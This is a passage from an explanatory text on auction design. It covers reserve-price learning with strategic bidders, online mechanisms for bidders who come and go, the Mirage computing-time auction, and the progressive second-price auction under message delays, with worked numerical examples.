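One proposal for that case is a reserve price that starts low and rises permanently once any bid passes a set threshold. With enough competition, a bidder gains little by staying under the threshold, since somebody else will probably cross it. In numerical examples, this raised revenue by up to 23 percent compared with the best constant reserve, while bidders had little to gain from lying.

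Another approach is to keep a bidder's own bids from affecting the price they will pay. When Michael Ostrovsky and Michael Schwarz tested new reserves in Yahoo's search advertising auctions, they left the highest bid in each auction out of their estimates. The new reserves raised revenue. In the example with the $30 rival, a seller using this method would look only at the $30 bid, and you could lower that figure only by bidding less than $30 and losing today. But with three or more bidders, some losing bids still affect the reserve, and the bidders who made them may win tomorrow.

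In *Incentive-Compatible Learning of Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh go further by setting each bidder's reserve from the other bidders' past bids. The seller earns nearly as much as with the best reserve they could set if they knew the distribution. The method requires at least two bidders, so it can't help in the single-buyer case that Amin and colleagues studied.

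In *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (Drutsa, 2019), the seller deals with one bidder at a time by setting everyone else's reserve price too high to accept. If bidders are impatient and their values never change, the seller's total loss grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds, which is hardly at all. But the seller gives up competition in every round.

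Large samples also help. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Empirical Revenue Maximization Algorithm with Endogenous Sampling* studies sellers who set the price that would have earned the most on past bids. As the number of bids grows, the effect that changing a few of them has on the price shrinks to zero. Large samples help less if one large advertiser places many of the bids. A seller can also choose the reserve price partly at random, so that a single bid changes only the odds of each reserve. *Revenue-Incentive Tradeoffs in Dynamic Reserve Pricing* (2021) borrows this idea from differential privacy, a method for hiding any one person's influence on published data, and works out how much revenue the seller gives up by using it.

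Even truthful bids don't give the seller all the information needed to set the best reserve, because people whose values are below the current reserve don't bid. If the reserve has always been $60 and four in ten potential bidders stayed out, the seller can't tell whether those four would have paid $55 or $5. *Offline Learning of Reserve Prices from Censored Bids* (Marla, Xu and Zhou, 2026) shows when a seller can still find the best reserve from such records. When the seller can't, and the distribution of values meets a common technical condition, the safest reserve is always below the lowest one already tried. In tests on eBay bids for Palm Pilot handheld computers, keeping the old opening price lost up to 54 percent of the best possible revenue.

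*Strategy-robust Online Learning in Contextual Pricing* (Huh and Kandasamy, 2025) combines secrecy with random prices. In its example, a bakery buys milk every day and underbids for a while to bring the price down. Under the proposed scheme, the dairy would learn only from bids on a secret random selection of days, so any one low bid would probably not affect later prices. On a few other random days, the dairy would ignore what it had learned and charge a random price.

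Random prices make untruthful bids expensive. Suppose the dairy charges a random price between $0 and $100 on one day in twenty. A bakery that values the milk at $80 but bids $40 fails to buy whenever the price falls between those amounts. It loses an average of $8 on such days, or 40 cents a day overall. Huh and Kandasamy proved that with both measures, bids are close to truthful in every Nash equilibrium. The computing time rises steeply as the seller demands more accuracy, and the guarantee still requires buyers to care less about later rounds than about earlier ones.

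## Bidders who arrive and leave at different times

In a series of auctions, bidders can choose when to show up as well as what to bid. A seller usually can't tell whether someone who appears on Tuesday was already interested on Monday, so arrival and departure times are private information, like values.

Parkes (2007), in *Online Mechanisms*, illustrates the problem with an ice cream seller who can make one cone an hour. An unsold cone melts. Three customers each want one cone:

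| Customer | Value | Present |
|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | both hours |
| B | $80 | both hours |
| C | $60 | second hour only |

Suppose the seller holds a separate second-price auction each hour. If everyone bids truthfully, A wins the first cone for $80 and B wins the second for $60. But A can do better by staying away for the first hour. B then wins unopposed and leaves, and A beats C in the second hour and pays $60. A can also bid $61 from the start, in which case B wins the first cone and A wins the second for $60. Either way, A's surplus rises from $20 to $40.

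A's bid still doesn't affect the price in the auction A wins, but A can choose which auction to win, and therefore which rivals set the price. A customer who wants a cone only in the hour they arrive has no such choice and should bid truthfully.

Waiting is risky for A: if C had valued the cone at $95, A would have paid $15 more by waiting. A has to guess what rivals will bid, as a bidder does when estimating the option value of losing, and here one of the rivals hasn't arrived yet.

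### Charging the lowest winning value

In 2000, Ron Lavi and Noam Nisan began the study of truthful auctions for bidders who come and go. The field is now called online mechanism design, where "online" means that the seller must decide without knowing who will arrive later.

Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and colleagues (2005), in *Online Auctions with Re-usable Goods*, remove A's reason to wait by changing the price. Bidders report a value, an arrival time and a departure time, and the auction works as follows:

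1. In each period, the highest bidder present who hasn't yet won gets the unit.
2. At the end of their reported stay, each winner pays the lowest value they could have reported and still won a unit at some point during that stay. This is called the critical value.

In the example, A still gets the first cone. If A had reported $70, B would have won the first cone and A the second. If A had reported less than $60, A would have lost to B and then to C. So A's critical value is $60. The table shows what A pays under each rule:

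| A's report | Separate second-price auctions | Critical-value payment |
|---|---|---|
| $100, both hours | $80 | $60 |
| $61, both hours | $60 | $60 |
| $100, second hour only | $60 | $60 |
| $100, first hour only | $80 | $80 |

This works only if the rule for choosing winners is monotonic, meaning that a bidder who wins with one report would also win with a higher value, an earlier arrival or a later departure, if the other bidders' reports stayed the same. Selling to the highest bidder present meets this condition. Bidders who haven't won yet have had no effect on earlier sales, so a longer stay only gives them more chances.

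Your price doesn't depend on the value you report, so the original proof still shows that lying about your value can't help you. Shortening your stay can't lower the price either, since any value that wins during a shorter stay also wins during a longer one. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy. Parkes also proves that if the rules involve no randomness, losers receive no payment, and nobody has to take part, then only a monotonic rule can make truthful reporting dominant.

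The bids have to be sealed. Suppose C can see A's bid, and plans to bid $1,000 if A bids $100 and $60 otherwise. If A truthfully bids $100, A can win only by beating B in the first hour, and pays $80. A would pay only $60 by bidding $90, because C would then bid $60.

### Lies about leaving

The proof covers only reports that shorten a bidder's stay, because it assumes that no bidder can claim to arrive earlier or leave later than they really do.

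The first half of the assumption is usually safe, because people can't bid before they know about the auction. Hajiaghayi and colleagues add that falsely claiming an early arrival wouldn't help anyone in this auction. But a bidder can gain by falsely claiming a late departure. Suppose A has to leave after the first hour. If A reports this honestly, A pays $80 for the first cone. If A claims to be staying for both hours, A still gets the first cone but pays only $60.

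Sellers can sometimes prevent bidders from reporting a later departure time than their real one. A café that auctions WiFi access can require bidders to be present for the whole of their reported stay. A computing centre can run a job immediately but hold back the results until the reported departure time, which makes them useless to a bidder who had to leave earlier.

### How much value the auction secures

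The seller can't always make the best use of the units without knowing who will arrive. Computer scientists measure the loss with a competitive ratio, which compares the auction's result with the best result possible with perfect foresight, in the worst case. This auction is 2-competitive, meaning that the winners' total value is always at least half of what it could have been with perfect foresight.

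To see why, suppose a bidder loses in the auction but would have won a unit under perfect foresight. That bidder was present when the unit went to someone else, who must have bid at least as much. Each actual winner can displace only one such bidder, so twice the winner's value is at least the combined value of the winner and the bidder they displaced.

In the ice cream example, the auction achieves the best possible total value of $180. It does much worse if one bidder values a unit at $100 and can wait, while two others value it at $99 and $98 and must leave after the first period. The $100 bidder gets the first unit, nobody is left to buy the second, and the total is $100. With foresight, the seller could have served the $99 bidder first and the $100 bidder second, for a total of $199.

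Hajiaghayi and colleagues proved that no truthful auction without randomness can guarantee more than half. Even if every bidder were honest, not knowing the future would limit the guarantee to about 62 percent, so requiring truthfulness lowers the guarantee by at most 12 percentage points.

The guarantee doesn't cover revenue. In the last example, the $100 bidder pays nothing, because any bid would have won the second unit. A VCG auction with perfect foresight would have sold the first unit to the $99 bidder for $98. Under a mild fairness condition, no truthful auction without randomness can guarantee any fixed share of VCG revenue.

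Computing jobs can arrive at any moment, not just on the hour. For jobs of equal length, Hajiaghayi and colleagues let a new job interrupt a running one. The interrupted job then has to start again. To prevent too many interruptions, the auction gives a running job's bid more weight the longer the job has run, reaching double by the time it finishes. The guaranteed total falls to a fifth of the best possible total.

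Lavi and Nisan (2015) proved in *Online Ascending Auctions for Gradually Expiring Items* that if bidders can lie freely about when they will leave, no truthful auction without randomness can guarantee any fixed share of the highest possible total value. The problem is that patient bidders can't get a lower price than hurried bidders for an immediate sale, or hurried bidders would pretend to be patient. So a patient bidder willing to pay that price could get the current unit by claiming to be in a hurry. To keep such bidders honest, the auction has to serve them immediately, but it has only one unit to sell at a time. With 50 units and 50 patient bidders who have nearly equal values, it may serve only one of them.

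Lavi and Nisan therefore gave up on dominant strategies. In one of their auctions, bidders compete for the current unit and all future units at the same time. At the end of each period, the current unit goes to its highest bidder, and prices for the remaining units carry over. In the ice cream example, A and B might at first claim one cone each at a price near zero. C's arrival would then push the price of the second cone to $60. If A and B expected this, they would compete harder for the first cone.

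The winners' total value is at least a third of the best possible if everyone who holds no claim to a unit keeps bidding on some unit priced below their value, even if it isn't the cheapest. This guarantee doesn't require predicting which unit each bidder will choose.

### Learning the price too late

A practical drawback of critical-value payments is that a winner can receive an item before learning its price. A gets the first cone immediately, but the price depends on whether C shows up, so A learns it only after the second hour. Cole, Dobzinski and Fleischer argue in *Prompt Mechanisms for Online Auctions* that this problem makes such auctions "essentially unusable". Their example is a tourist who wins a ticket to a Las Vegas show and then doesn't know how much money is left for the rest of the holiday. The seller also has to collect the payment later, and the winner has to trust the seller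 to calculate it honestly.

Their alternative sets the price no later than when the winner gets the unit. Each unit has a provisional winner. A new bidder competes for the unit with the lowest provisional bid among those available during their stay, and becomes its provisional winner if their own bid is higher. If A happens to come first and claims the first cone, B competes for the second. A then gets a cone for free, and B pays $60 after C arrives and loses.

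This also guarantees half of the best possible total, but only if the seller already knows when bidders arrive and leave. When departure times are private, the best prompt auction that Cole and colleagues found uses randomness, and its guarantee shrinks as the number of units grows.

### Selling a single item to a stream of bidders

A seller with one item must decide when to stop waiting for a better offer. This resembles the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews applicants one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. With many applicants in random order, the best plan is to reject the first 37 percent (1/e) and then hire the next one who is better than everyone so far.

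Parkes shows that a bidder can gain by hiding if an auction copies this plan. Six bidders are expected, so the seller observes the first two, who bid $6 and $2, and then waits for a bid above $6. The third bidder offers $4, and the fourth offers $8 and wins, paying $6. But if the $6 bidder had stayed hidden until after the $4 bidder arrived, the seller would have observed bids of $2 and $4 and set the price at $4, and the $6 bidder would have won at that price.

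*Adaptive Limited-Supply Online Auctions* (Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Parkes, 2004) studies auctions of this kind. In the truthful version that Parkes describes, when the observation period ends, the highest bidder so far can buy at the second-highest bid so far. So the $6 bidder wins for $2 by arriving on time. If the highest bidder has already left, the next bidder to beat that bid wins and pays the amount they had to beat.

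With many bidders, the one with the highest value wins at least about 37 percent of the time, and average revenue is at least about 14 percent of the second-highest value. The seller must know how many bidders to expect, and high-value bidders must be no more likely to arrive early than late. But the auction remains truthful even if bidders can lie about when they will leave.

### When the seller can forecast demand

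None of these auctions requires the seller to know how likely each kind of bidder is to arrive. A seller who does know can aim for the highest total value on average. Bergemann and Välimäki (2010), in *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism*, extended VCG to this case. In each period, bidders report their current information, and the seller chooses the allocation with the highest expected total value, counting later periods too. Each bidder then pays

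the others' expected value if the seller had ignored this bidder in the current period − their expected value under the actual allocation.

Both amounts cover the current period and all later ones, and assume that the bidder takes no part in the later ones.

Suppose everyone knows that C comes to the ice cream stand half the time. If the seller ignored A, B would get the first cone and C would get the second when present, for an expected value of $80 + $30 = $110. If A takes the first cone, B gets the second and C gets nothing, for a value of $80. A therefore pays the $30 difference immediately, whether or not C turns up. B pays $60 in the second hour if C is there, and nothing otherwise. Under the critical-value rule, A would have paid $60 if C came and nothing if not, which also averages $30.

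The payment also covers what other buyers lose by having to wait. In Said's earlier example, where each day's wait reduced a buyer's surplus by a tenth, the $80 buyer delays the $60 and $30 buyers by a day each. They lose $6 and $2.70, so the pivot payment is $8.70, which is also the price the $80 buyer paid in the ascending auction. Said proved that a series of ascending auctions gives the same result as the dynamic pivot mechanism throughout that model, so buyers can avoid the mechanism's more complicated rules.

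The seller already maximises total value, and, as in an ordinary VCG auction, a truthful bidder's surplus equals the amount their presence adds to that total. But here the total is a forecast, so bidders can be sure they won't gain by lying only if the other bidders are truthful and the forecast is right. If A knows that C isn't coming today, A can hide for the first hour and get the second cone for free instead of paying $30. Truthful reporting is therefore an equilibrium but not a dominant strategy.

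In this equilibrium, nobody would change their report after learning the others' current values, but they might regret their report later. For example, if A pays $30 and C then doesn't arrive, A would have done better to wait.

The designer needs to know a great deal about the future, including how likely new bidders are to arrive, what their values are likely to be and how values change over time. Bergemann and Välimäki assume that the bidders know all this too, and that each bidder's information is independent of the others'. Even with a perfect forecast, finding the best allocation can take too much computation. Parkes notes that bidders still have little to gain by lying if the mechanism closely approximates the best allocation. *An MDP-Based Approach to Online Mechanism Design*, by Parkes and Singh, presents an earlier mechanism based on forecasts that also allows for bidders who misreport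 when they arrive and leave.

### Keeping the money among the bidders

The pivot payments go to the seller or organiser, which is a drawback for a group that just wants to share something it already owns, such as a computer. In *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, Athey and Segal (2013) designed a version in which the bidders' payments to one another add up to zero. A bidder pays the others if the bidder's report lowers their expected gains, and receives money if the report raises them.

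Suppose the three customers own the ice cream machine together. Everyone knows B's and C's values and that C will come, but A's value is equally likely to be $100 or $40. If it is $100, A and B get the cones, and the total value to B and C is $80. If it is $40, B and C get the cones, and their total is $140. Before A reports, their expected total is $110. A pays them $30 after reporting $100 and receives $30 from them after reporting $40. The $60 difference equals what A would pay for a cone under the pivot mechanism, so A has the same reason to be honest.

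But B and C might not want to take part if they may have to pay A $30. To ensure that everyone takes part willingly, Athey and Segal need further conditions, including that the participants are patient enough. The dynamic pivot mechanism doesn't need such conditions.

Both mechanisms may also have bad equilibria. *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism* shows that the only equilibria left after ruling out weakly dominated strategies may be inefficient. It proposes a mechanism in which each participant can guarantee themselves a specific expected payoff by being truthful. These payoffs add up to the highest possible expected total, so nobody can expect more than their guaranteed amount in any equilibrium, and groups gain nothing by colluding.

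### Mirage, an auction for computing time

A system called Mirage sold computing time, like the processor auction that Drexler and Miller proposed in 1988. Starting in December 2004, it was used to share a network of 148 wireless sensors at Intel's research lab in Berkeley. In its first four months, 11 research projects together won 312,148 sensor-hours and paid for them in a virtual currency.

Mirage held a first-price auction for sensor time every hour, rather than a second-price one. Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues (2005) knew the rules weren't strategy-proof, but they wanted a working system quickly and wanted to see whether people would try to manipulate it, as they explain in *Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator*. Users could ask, for example, for any 32 sensors for 8 hours at some point in the next two days. The software ranked requests by the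 amount bid per sensor-hour and fitted in as many as it could.

Users found four ways to exploit the system:

- **Bidding low when demand was low.** Bids were public at first, and one user often bid just 1 or 2 units of currency when nobody else was bidding.
- **Revising bids.** Users could raise a low bid if competition appeared, but in practice they rarely changed it more than once. Some bids were therefore still too low when the auction closed, and the sensors could go to the wrong project.
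- **Asking for less time.** Mirage sold time up to 72 hours ahead, and one new hour became available every hour. When everything was booked, a 32-hour request had to wait for 32 new hours, while a 16-hour request could win after 16, whatever the two users had bid. Users kept shortening their requests until winning ones were as short as 2 hours, even though some experiments needed longer.
- **Splitting a request.** Before a conference deadline, one user bid 1,590 for 97 sensors for 32 hours, or about 0.51 per sensor-hour. Another wanted the same 97 sensors for 4 hours. They bid 130 for 40 of them, or about 0.81 per sensor-hour, and won. This left no room for anyone who needed all 97, so they picked up the other 57 for a total of 6.

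The last user paid 136 in all. Outbidding the rival on all 97 sensors would have cost about 199.

On 29 March 2005, Ng and colleagues switched to sealed bids, extended the booking period to 104 hours, and required all bookings to start within the first 72, so any request up to the 32-hour maximum could compete as soon as a new starting time became available. These changes ended the race to ask for less time and greatly reduced the use of the first two strategies, but users then discovered the fourth. Ng and colleagues planned to add a second method that would search for the best overall combination of requests, run it alongside the ranking method, and use whichever result was better. They also considered limiting each user to one bid at a time and charging a fee for revisions.

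Mirage shows that users will misstate what they need when the timing rules reward it, but it used a first-price rule, so it didn't test critical-value payments. Ng and colleagues expected that even if each hourly auction were strategy-proof, users would have a reason to wait for a cheaper hour, as A did at the ice cream stand. As one remedy, they suggested tracking what each winner would have paid in every later auction during their stay and charging them the lowest of those prices.

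*Online Mechanism and Virtual Currency Design for Distributed Systems* (Ng, 2011) later presented Roller, an auction that also sells computing time in advance. Roller is strategy-proof for the value and size of a request, but the operator has to choose between trade-offs for timing.

Users also have to know what they need and what it is worth to them. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues point out in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* that researchers struggle to predict how much computing time an experiment will take, or to put a price on four hours of it when a deadline is a week away. Virtual currency makes pricing harder because users may not know what else they could buy with it. Shneidman and colleagues suggested charging real money instead, though they expected researchers to dislike losing computing time to better-funded colleagues.

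## Sharing a divisible resource through delayed messages

Mirage's users asked for whole sensors for whole hours, but a network link's capacity can be divided into shares of any size, and someone who gets 40 units might want 10 more at the right price. Bids for capacity usually travel over the network, so each takes effect after a delay, and by then the other bids may have changed.

Lazar and Semret (1998) proposed an auction for this situation in *Design, Analysis and Simulation of the Progressive Second Price Auction*. Each bid consists of one quantity and one price per unit. Bidders can see one another's bids and revise their own until nobody wants to change again. Lazar and Semret expected most bidders to be programs that buy capacity in bulk.

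### Why a bid has only two numbers

A single number can describe what one ticket is worth to you, but a video service that could use anything from 0 to 80 units of capacity has a different value for each amount. Suppose its marginal value, the value of one more unit, is about $16 for the first unit and falls by 20 cents with each further unit, so the 50th is worth about $6.

In a VCG auction, honesty would still be a dominant strategy, but each bidder would have to report a whole curve. Yang and Hajek (2007) point out in *VCG-Kelly Mechanisms for Allocation of Divisible Goods* that describing such a curve can take infinitely many numbers, which makes the messages impractical.

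Lazar and Semret also considered dividing the capacity into small units and auctioning each separately, but this would require an enormous number of bids. Jeffrey MacKie-Mason and Hal Varian had proposed putting a bid in every packet of data. The sender of each delivered packet would pay the highest bid among the packets the network dropped. Truthful bidding is optimal under that rule, but routers would have to sort packets by bid and keep accounts for each packet.

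A bid in the progressive second-price auction is a quantity q and a unit price p. It is truthful if p is the bidder's marginal value at q. The video service could truthfully bid for 20 units at $12, 50 units at $6 or 60 units at $4. Each bid reveals one point on the service's marginal value curve, and the service has to choose which one.

### The allocation and the payment

The seller serves the highest-priced bids first. If Q is the total capacity, bidder i receives

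a_i = the smaller of q_i and (Q − all quantities that others request at prices of p_i or more),

or nothing if the amount in brackets is negative. Bidder i then pays

c_i = the sum, over every other bidder j, of p_j × (what j would get without i − what j gets with i).

So each winner pays for the units the other bidders lose because of that winner, at the prices they bid. If every bidder asks for the whole capacity, this is an ordinary second-price auction.

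Lazar and Semret illustrate the rules with a bidder who values every unit at $10. There are 100 units and five rivals:

| Rival's bid | Gets if you stay away | Gets if you take 70 units |
|---|---|---|
| 30 units at $12 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 units at $7 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 units at $4 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 units at $2 | 10 | 0 |
| 100 units at $1 | 20 | 0 |

Your units come from the lowest bidders first. The first 20 cost you $1 each, the next 10 cost $2, and so on up to the last 30, which cost $12 each. Lazar and Semret compare this to a progressive income tax, where the rate rises with the amount. The table shows your surplus for different quantities:

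| Units you take | Value to you | Payment | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $200 | $20 | $180 |
| 50 | $500 | $120 | $380 |
| 70 | $700 | $260 | $440 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $620 | $380 |

You do best with 70 units, because every unit after that costs $12 and is worth only $10 to you. You don't have to work this out yourself. If you bid for all 100 units at $10, the $12 rival is still served first, and you get the same 70 units for the same $260. Ties aside, bidding for all 100 units at $10 is right whatever your rivals bid. Lazar and Semret note that if every bidder has a constant value per unit, as you do, and no budget limit, the auction is equivalent to Vickrey's.

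The new difficulty comes from values that fall as the bidder gets more.

### Three results

Lazar and Semret's theorems assume elastic demand, meaning that a bidder's marginal value changes smoothly and falls at some minimum rate or faster until it reaches zero, where it can stay. The video service fits this description, but the bidder who values every unit at $10 doesn't.

**A truthful bid is close to the best reply.** Hold the rivals' bids fixed, and suppose they would take up all the capacity at prices above zero, which a reserve price guarantees. Then for any small amount ε, some truthful bid earns within ε of the most the bidder could earn with any bid. To find it, let z be the largest quantity the bidder can afford and can still get by bidding its marginal value at that quantity. The bidder asks for

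z − ε ÷ (value of the first unit),

at the marginal value of that slightly smaller quantity.

Suppose the video service faces the five rivals above. It should take 50 units, because the 50th costs $4 and is worth about $6, while the 51st would cost $7. If ε is $5, it asks for 5/16 of a unit less than 50, or 49.69 units, at $6.06. Asking for slightly less lets it truthfully bid a slightly higher price and so avoid a tie, in which neither bidder would get the units they both asked for.

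**A truthful ε-Nash equilibrium exists** whenever ε and the reserve price are both above zero. Each bidder's reply changes smoothly as the rivals' bids change, so by a standard fixed-point theorem there is at least one set of bids in which everyone is making their truthful reply to everyone else.

**The equilibrium is nearly efficient.** Suppose one bidder holds units that another values more at the margin. The second bidder could take some of them at a price below what they are worth to that bidder, so in equilibrium any such difference must be small. This theorem also assumes that budgets don't limit anyone, that marginal values never fall by more than some amount κ per unit, and that every share anyone receives is larger than √(ε/κ). The total value is then within

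4Q√(εκ)

of the highest possible.

That guarantee can be loose. With 100 units, an ε of $5 and marginal values that fall by at most 40 cents per unit, it allows a loss of up to $566. In Lazar and Semret's simulations, the total value was around $1,950, and raising ε from near zero to $100 changed it by less than 2 percent.

The equilibrium result extends to networks in which every link runs its own auction. A user whose data crosses several links can send only as much as their smallest share allows, so extra capacity on the other links is wasted. Lazar and Semret proved that a user with a fixed route loses nothing by placing the same bid on every link along that route. Each link's seller needs to know only the bids for that link.

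### What is weaker than in Vickrey's auction

In this auction, unlike Vickrey's, you have to see your rivals' bids to choose a quantity.

Suppose the rival who bid for 20 units at $7 leaves. If the video service keeps its bid of 50 units at $6, it pays $60 and has a surplus of $490. If it instead asks for about 60 units at a little over $4, it pays $100 and has a surplus of $500. Both bids are truthful, but each is best against only one set of rivals, so the service has no dominant strategy.

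The first theorem also assumes that rivals' bids stay fixed, but rivals can respond. Suppose two companies, A and B, share 100 units. Each values its first unit at about $20 and each further unit at 20 cents less than the one before, and the reserve price is close to zero. The efficient split is 50 units each, where one more unit would be worth $10 to either company.

Now A bids untruthfully for 60 units at $20. B sees that only 40 units are available at any price it would pay, so it asks for about 40 at $12. A gets its 60 units and pays almost nothing, because B no longer asks for those units. A ends up $90 better off than it would with 50 free units. Neither company can gain by changing its bid alone, so this is also an equilibrium, but an inefficient one.

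In *Multiple equilibria in symmetric strategies for simultaneous auctions in next-generation bandwidth markets*, Beltrán and Roggendorf therefore stress that the case for truthful bidding here applies only to short-sighted bidders, who don't anticipate what their rivals will do next.

They also show how a bidder can misread rivals' bids when several sellers each run an auction. In their example, two sellers have 10 units each. A buyer values the first unit at about $10 and each further unit at $1 less. The rival bids are:

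- at the first seller, 9 units at $11 and 14 units at $10;
- at the second seller, 8 units at $2 and 14 units at $1.

If the buyer puts all these bids in one list, the rivals seem to want 23 units at $10 or more when only 20 are for sale, so the buyer concludes that nothing is worth bidding for. But the rivals bidding to the first seller can't win more than that seller's 10 units. If the buyer counts only the units each rival would actually win, the best choice is 8 units at $2.

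Buyers and sellers in a large market may each see only some of the bids. Blazek and Harris (2025), in *Bipartiteness in Progressive Second-Price Multi-Auction Networks with Perfect Substitute*, model a market where each participant knows only about the auctions they take part in. When two sellers share buyers, a changed bid at one can affect the other, and Blazek and Harris map how far such effects can spread. They don't attempt a full proof that the whole market settles into one equilibrium.

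### How long the bidding takes to settle

The theorems say that an equilibrium exists, but bidders still have to find it. Lazar and Semret built software for this, which people had been able to try over the Web since December 1995. Each bidding program follows a simple routine:

1. Compute the truthful near-best reply to the latest bids it has received.
2. Send the new bid if that would raise its surplus by more than ε.
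3. Wait about a second and start again.

Here ε works like a fee for each bid. Lazar and Semret call the routine selfish and short-sighted because a program never accepts a temporary loss for a later gain. If the bids stop changing, they form an ε-Nash equilibrium, since no program can gain more than the fee by bidding again.

Lazar and Semret simulated auctions of 100 units with a $5 fee, in which each bidder's maximum price per unit was between $10 and $20. They tried 11 group sizes, from 2 to 96 bidders, and ran each ten times with new random values. Bidders sent an average of 11.9 bids each before the auction settled. The total number of bids grew roughly with the square of the number of bidders. The curve they drew beside their results, n + n²/10 for n bidders, gives 300 bids for 50 bidders.

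The time needed grew more slowly, because the programs worked in parallel. In small groups, adding bidders even made the auction settle sooner. Two bidders take turns raising the price in small steps, but with ten, the other nine have already raised the price by the time each bidder bids again, so each makes a bigger jump.

A higher fee means fewer bids but a less efficient result. In *Probabilistic Analysis of the Rapid Convergence*, Jia and Caines describe the settling time as inversely proportional to the fee, so halving the fee roughly doubles the settling time. They designed a faster version without a fee, in which bidders choose prices from a fixed list. With N bidders, it reaches a common price in at most 2(N−1) steps, or 28 steps for 15 bidders, and usually in far fewer. But everyone has to bid at the same time, so that result doesn't cover late messages. According to Blazek and Harris,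 Jia and Caines later worked with Qu on versions for networks, where bidders act at different times and messages can be late by up to a fixed limit.

The market-clearing price is the one at which buyers together want exactly the amount for sale. Maillé (2007) proved in *Market clearing price and equilibria of the progressive second price mechanism* that as the fee shrinks towards zero, all users' bid prices at equilibrium, once the bids have settled, approach this price. In the example with two companies, truthful bids would end up close to $10.

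### Equilibria that earn the seller nothing

Maillé's result concerns the prices people bid. What they pay can be much lower.

Suppose A and B each ask for 50 units at $10, and there is no reserve price. Each gets what it asked for. If A left, B's bid would still be for 50 units, so under the payment formula B loses nothing from A's presence, and A pays nothing. For the same reason, B pays nothing. In a VCG auction with full curves, each would pay $250, the amount its 50 units would have been worth to the other bidder.

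Now suppose B asks for 55 units at $9, which is also truthful. The split is still 50 units each, but A pays $45 for the five units B asked for and didn't get. With a fee of $5, both sets of bids are ε-Nash equilibria, so the seller's revenue depends on which equilibrium the bidders reach.

Blazek, Olson and Harris (2025), in *The Effects of Latency on a Progressive Second-Price Auction*, found such equilibria in a much larger auction. They simulated 100 buyers competing for 1,000 units, with a fee of $5 and no budget limits. Each buyer's first unit was worth between $10 and $20, and each could use between 50 and 100 units, so the buyers could together use far more than was available.

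Buyers reached the zero-revenue equilibria by alternating between two kinds of bid. One was the truthful near-best reply, and the other was a compromise in which a buyer requested the average of their last request and the amount they had received, bidding their true marginal value for that average amount. The compromises gradually eliminated requests that the seller couldn't meet, so buyers no longer had a reason to pay.

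Blazek and colleagues use compromise bids to find these equilibria, and don't argue that such bids are rational. But buyers who follow the ordinary routine will stay in such an equilibrium if their first bids happen to put them there. Whether an organised minority could steer everyone else towards one is an open question.

A reserve price solves the problem if the seller gets it right. The table shows averages over 100 sets of random first bids:

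| Reserve price | Average bid price | Total value | Buyers' surplus | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $13.40 | $15,545 | $15,545 | $0 |
| $6 | $13.40 | $15,545 | $9,545 | $6,000 |
| $12 | $13.37 | $15,537 | $3,537 | $12,000 |
| $14 | $14.12 | $12,623 | $1,602 | $11,021 |
| $16 | $16.13 | $5,785 | $441 | $5,344 |

A reserve price of up to $12 moves money from the buyers to the seller and barely changes who gets the capacity. A reserve above the clearing price leaves part of the capacity unsold. At a reserve of $14, the revenue corresponds to sales of only about 787 units.

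The reserve also makes revenue more predictable. In the example with A and B, the seller earned $0 in one equilibrium and $45 in the other. With a reserve of $8, the seller earns $800 and $805.

To set a reserve just below the clearing price, though, the seller has to know roughly what that price is, and the auction is meant for sellers who don't know the demand. Maillé's result suggests that the seller could estimate the price from the bids in an earlier equilibrium. But buyers who expected this would have a reason to bid low, as in any repeated auction where the seller learns from past bids.

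Other auctions can also bring in little revenue. Yang and Hajek designed one in which each bid is a single number and the seller fills in the rest of the value curve with a standard shape. If every link has enough competition, all its Nash equilibria are efficient, but the seller can earn anything from almost nothing up to the clearing price on every unit, depending on the shape chosen. Lazar and Semret's payment formula in effect counts anything beyond the quantity a bidder asked for as worthless to that bidder, which is why A and B could pay nothing.

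### Random delays

Blazek and colleagues then tested the effect of delays. They set the reserve at $12, kept the buyers' first bids the same throughout, and had everyone follow Lazar and Semret's routine. They randomized how long each bid took to arrive and how long each buyer waited before looking at the market again. Buyers on an auction site may also get chances to bid at random times, but here a bid could be out of date by the time it counted.

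Both delays followed Weibull distributions, which are often used to model waiting times. With the chosen parameters, a bid took about 1.3 seconds to arrive on average, and a buyer looked at the market about every 1.2 seconds. Most bids arrived sooner than the average, but around 4 percent took more than five seconds. A buyer could therefore work out a new bid before the previous one had reached the seller.

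Blazek and colleagues were surprised that the bidding always settled, because a reply that was nearly the best when a buyer sent it might no longer be when it arrived. As they raised the average message delay to about 24 seconds, average bid prices and the buyers' total surplus stayed the same, within the margin of error.

They also compared each buyer's results over 100 runs with different random delays. They counted 62 buyers who received some capacity and 28 who never did, which leaves 10 of the 100 buyers unaccounted for. For some buyers, the value received and the amount paid had standard deviations of more than $25, but the standard deviation of the surplus was less than $1.30 for every buyer.

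Blazek and colleagues call this remarkable, but the reserve price probably explains much of it. When bids settle at around $13.40 and the reserve is $12, an extra unit costs a buyer between about $12 and $13.40, and it is worth about $13.40 to any buyer sharing the last of the capacity. If such a buyer gets two more units in one run than in another, the value rises by almost $27 and the payment by at least $24, so the surplus changes by less than $3. Without a reserve, the same buyer might pay anything from nothing to nearly the full price. The experiment therefore shows that delays add little uncertainty once a well-chosen reserve has removed most of the uncertainty about payments, but not that surplus would be as steady without a reserve.

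### Buyers who are 17 times slower

Speed could still matter if some buyers are faster than others. To test this, Blazek and colleagues created 50 pairs of twin buyers with identical values. One twin in each pair had the same delays as before. The other twin's delays were 17 times longer, so it checked the market about every 21 seconds and its bids took about 22 seconds to arrive.

Once the auction had settled, the twins' surpluses were indistinguishable. As the bids approach equilibrium, buyers have less and less reason to change them, so the slow twin eventually catches up.

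Before that, the slow twin did worse. Blazek and colleagues plotted one typical pair over time. Each twin got about the same surplus when it updated its bid. But rivals' bids soon eroded that surplus, and the fast twin could respond while the slow one was still waiting. The fast twin therefore had a positive surplus more of the time.

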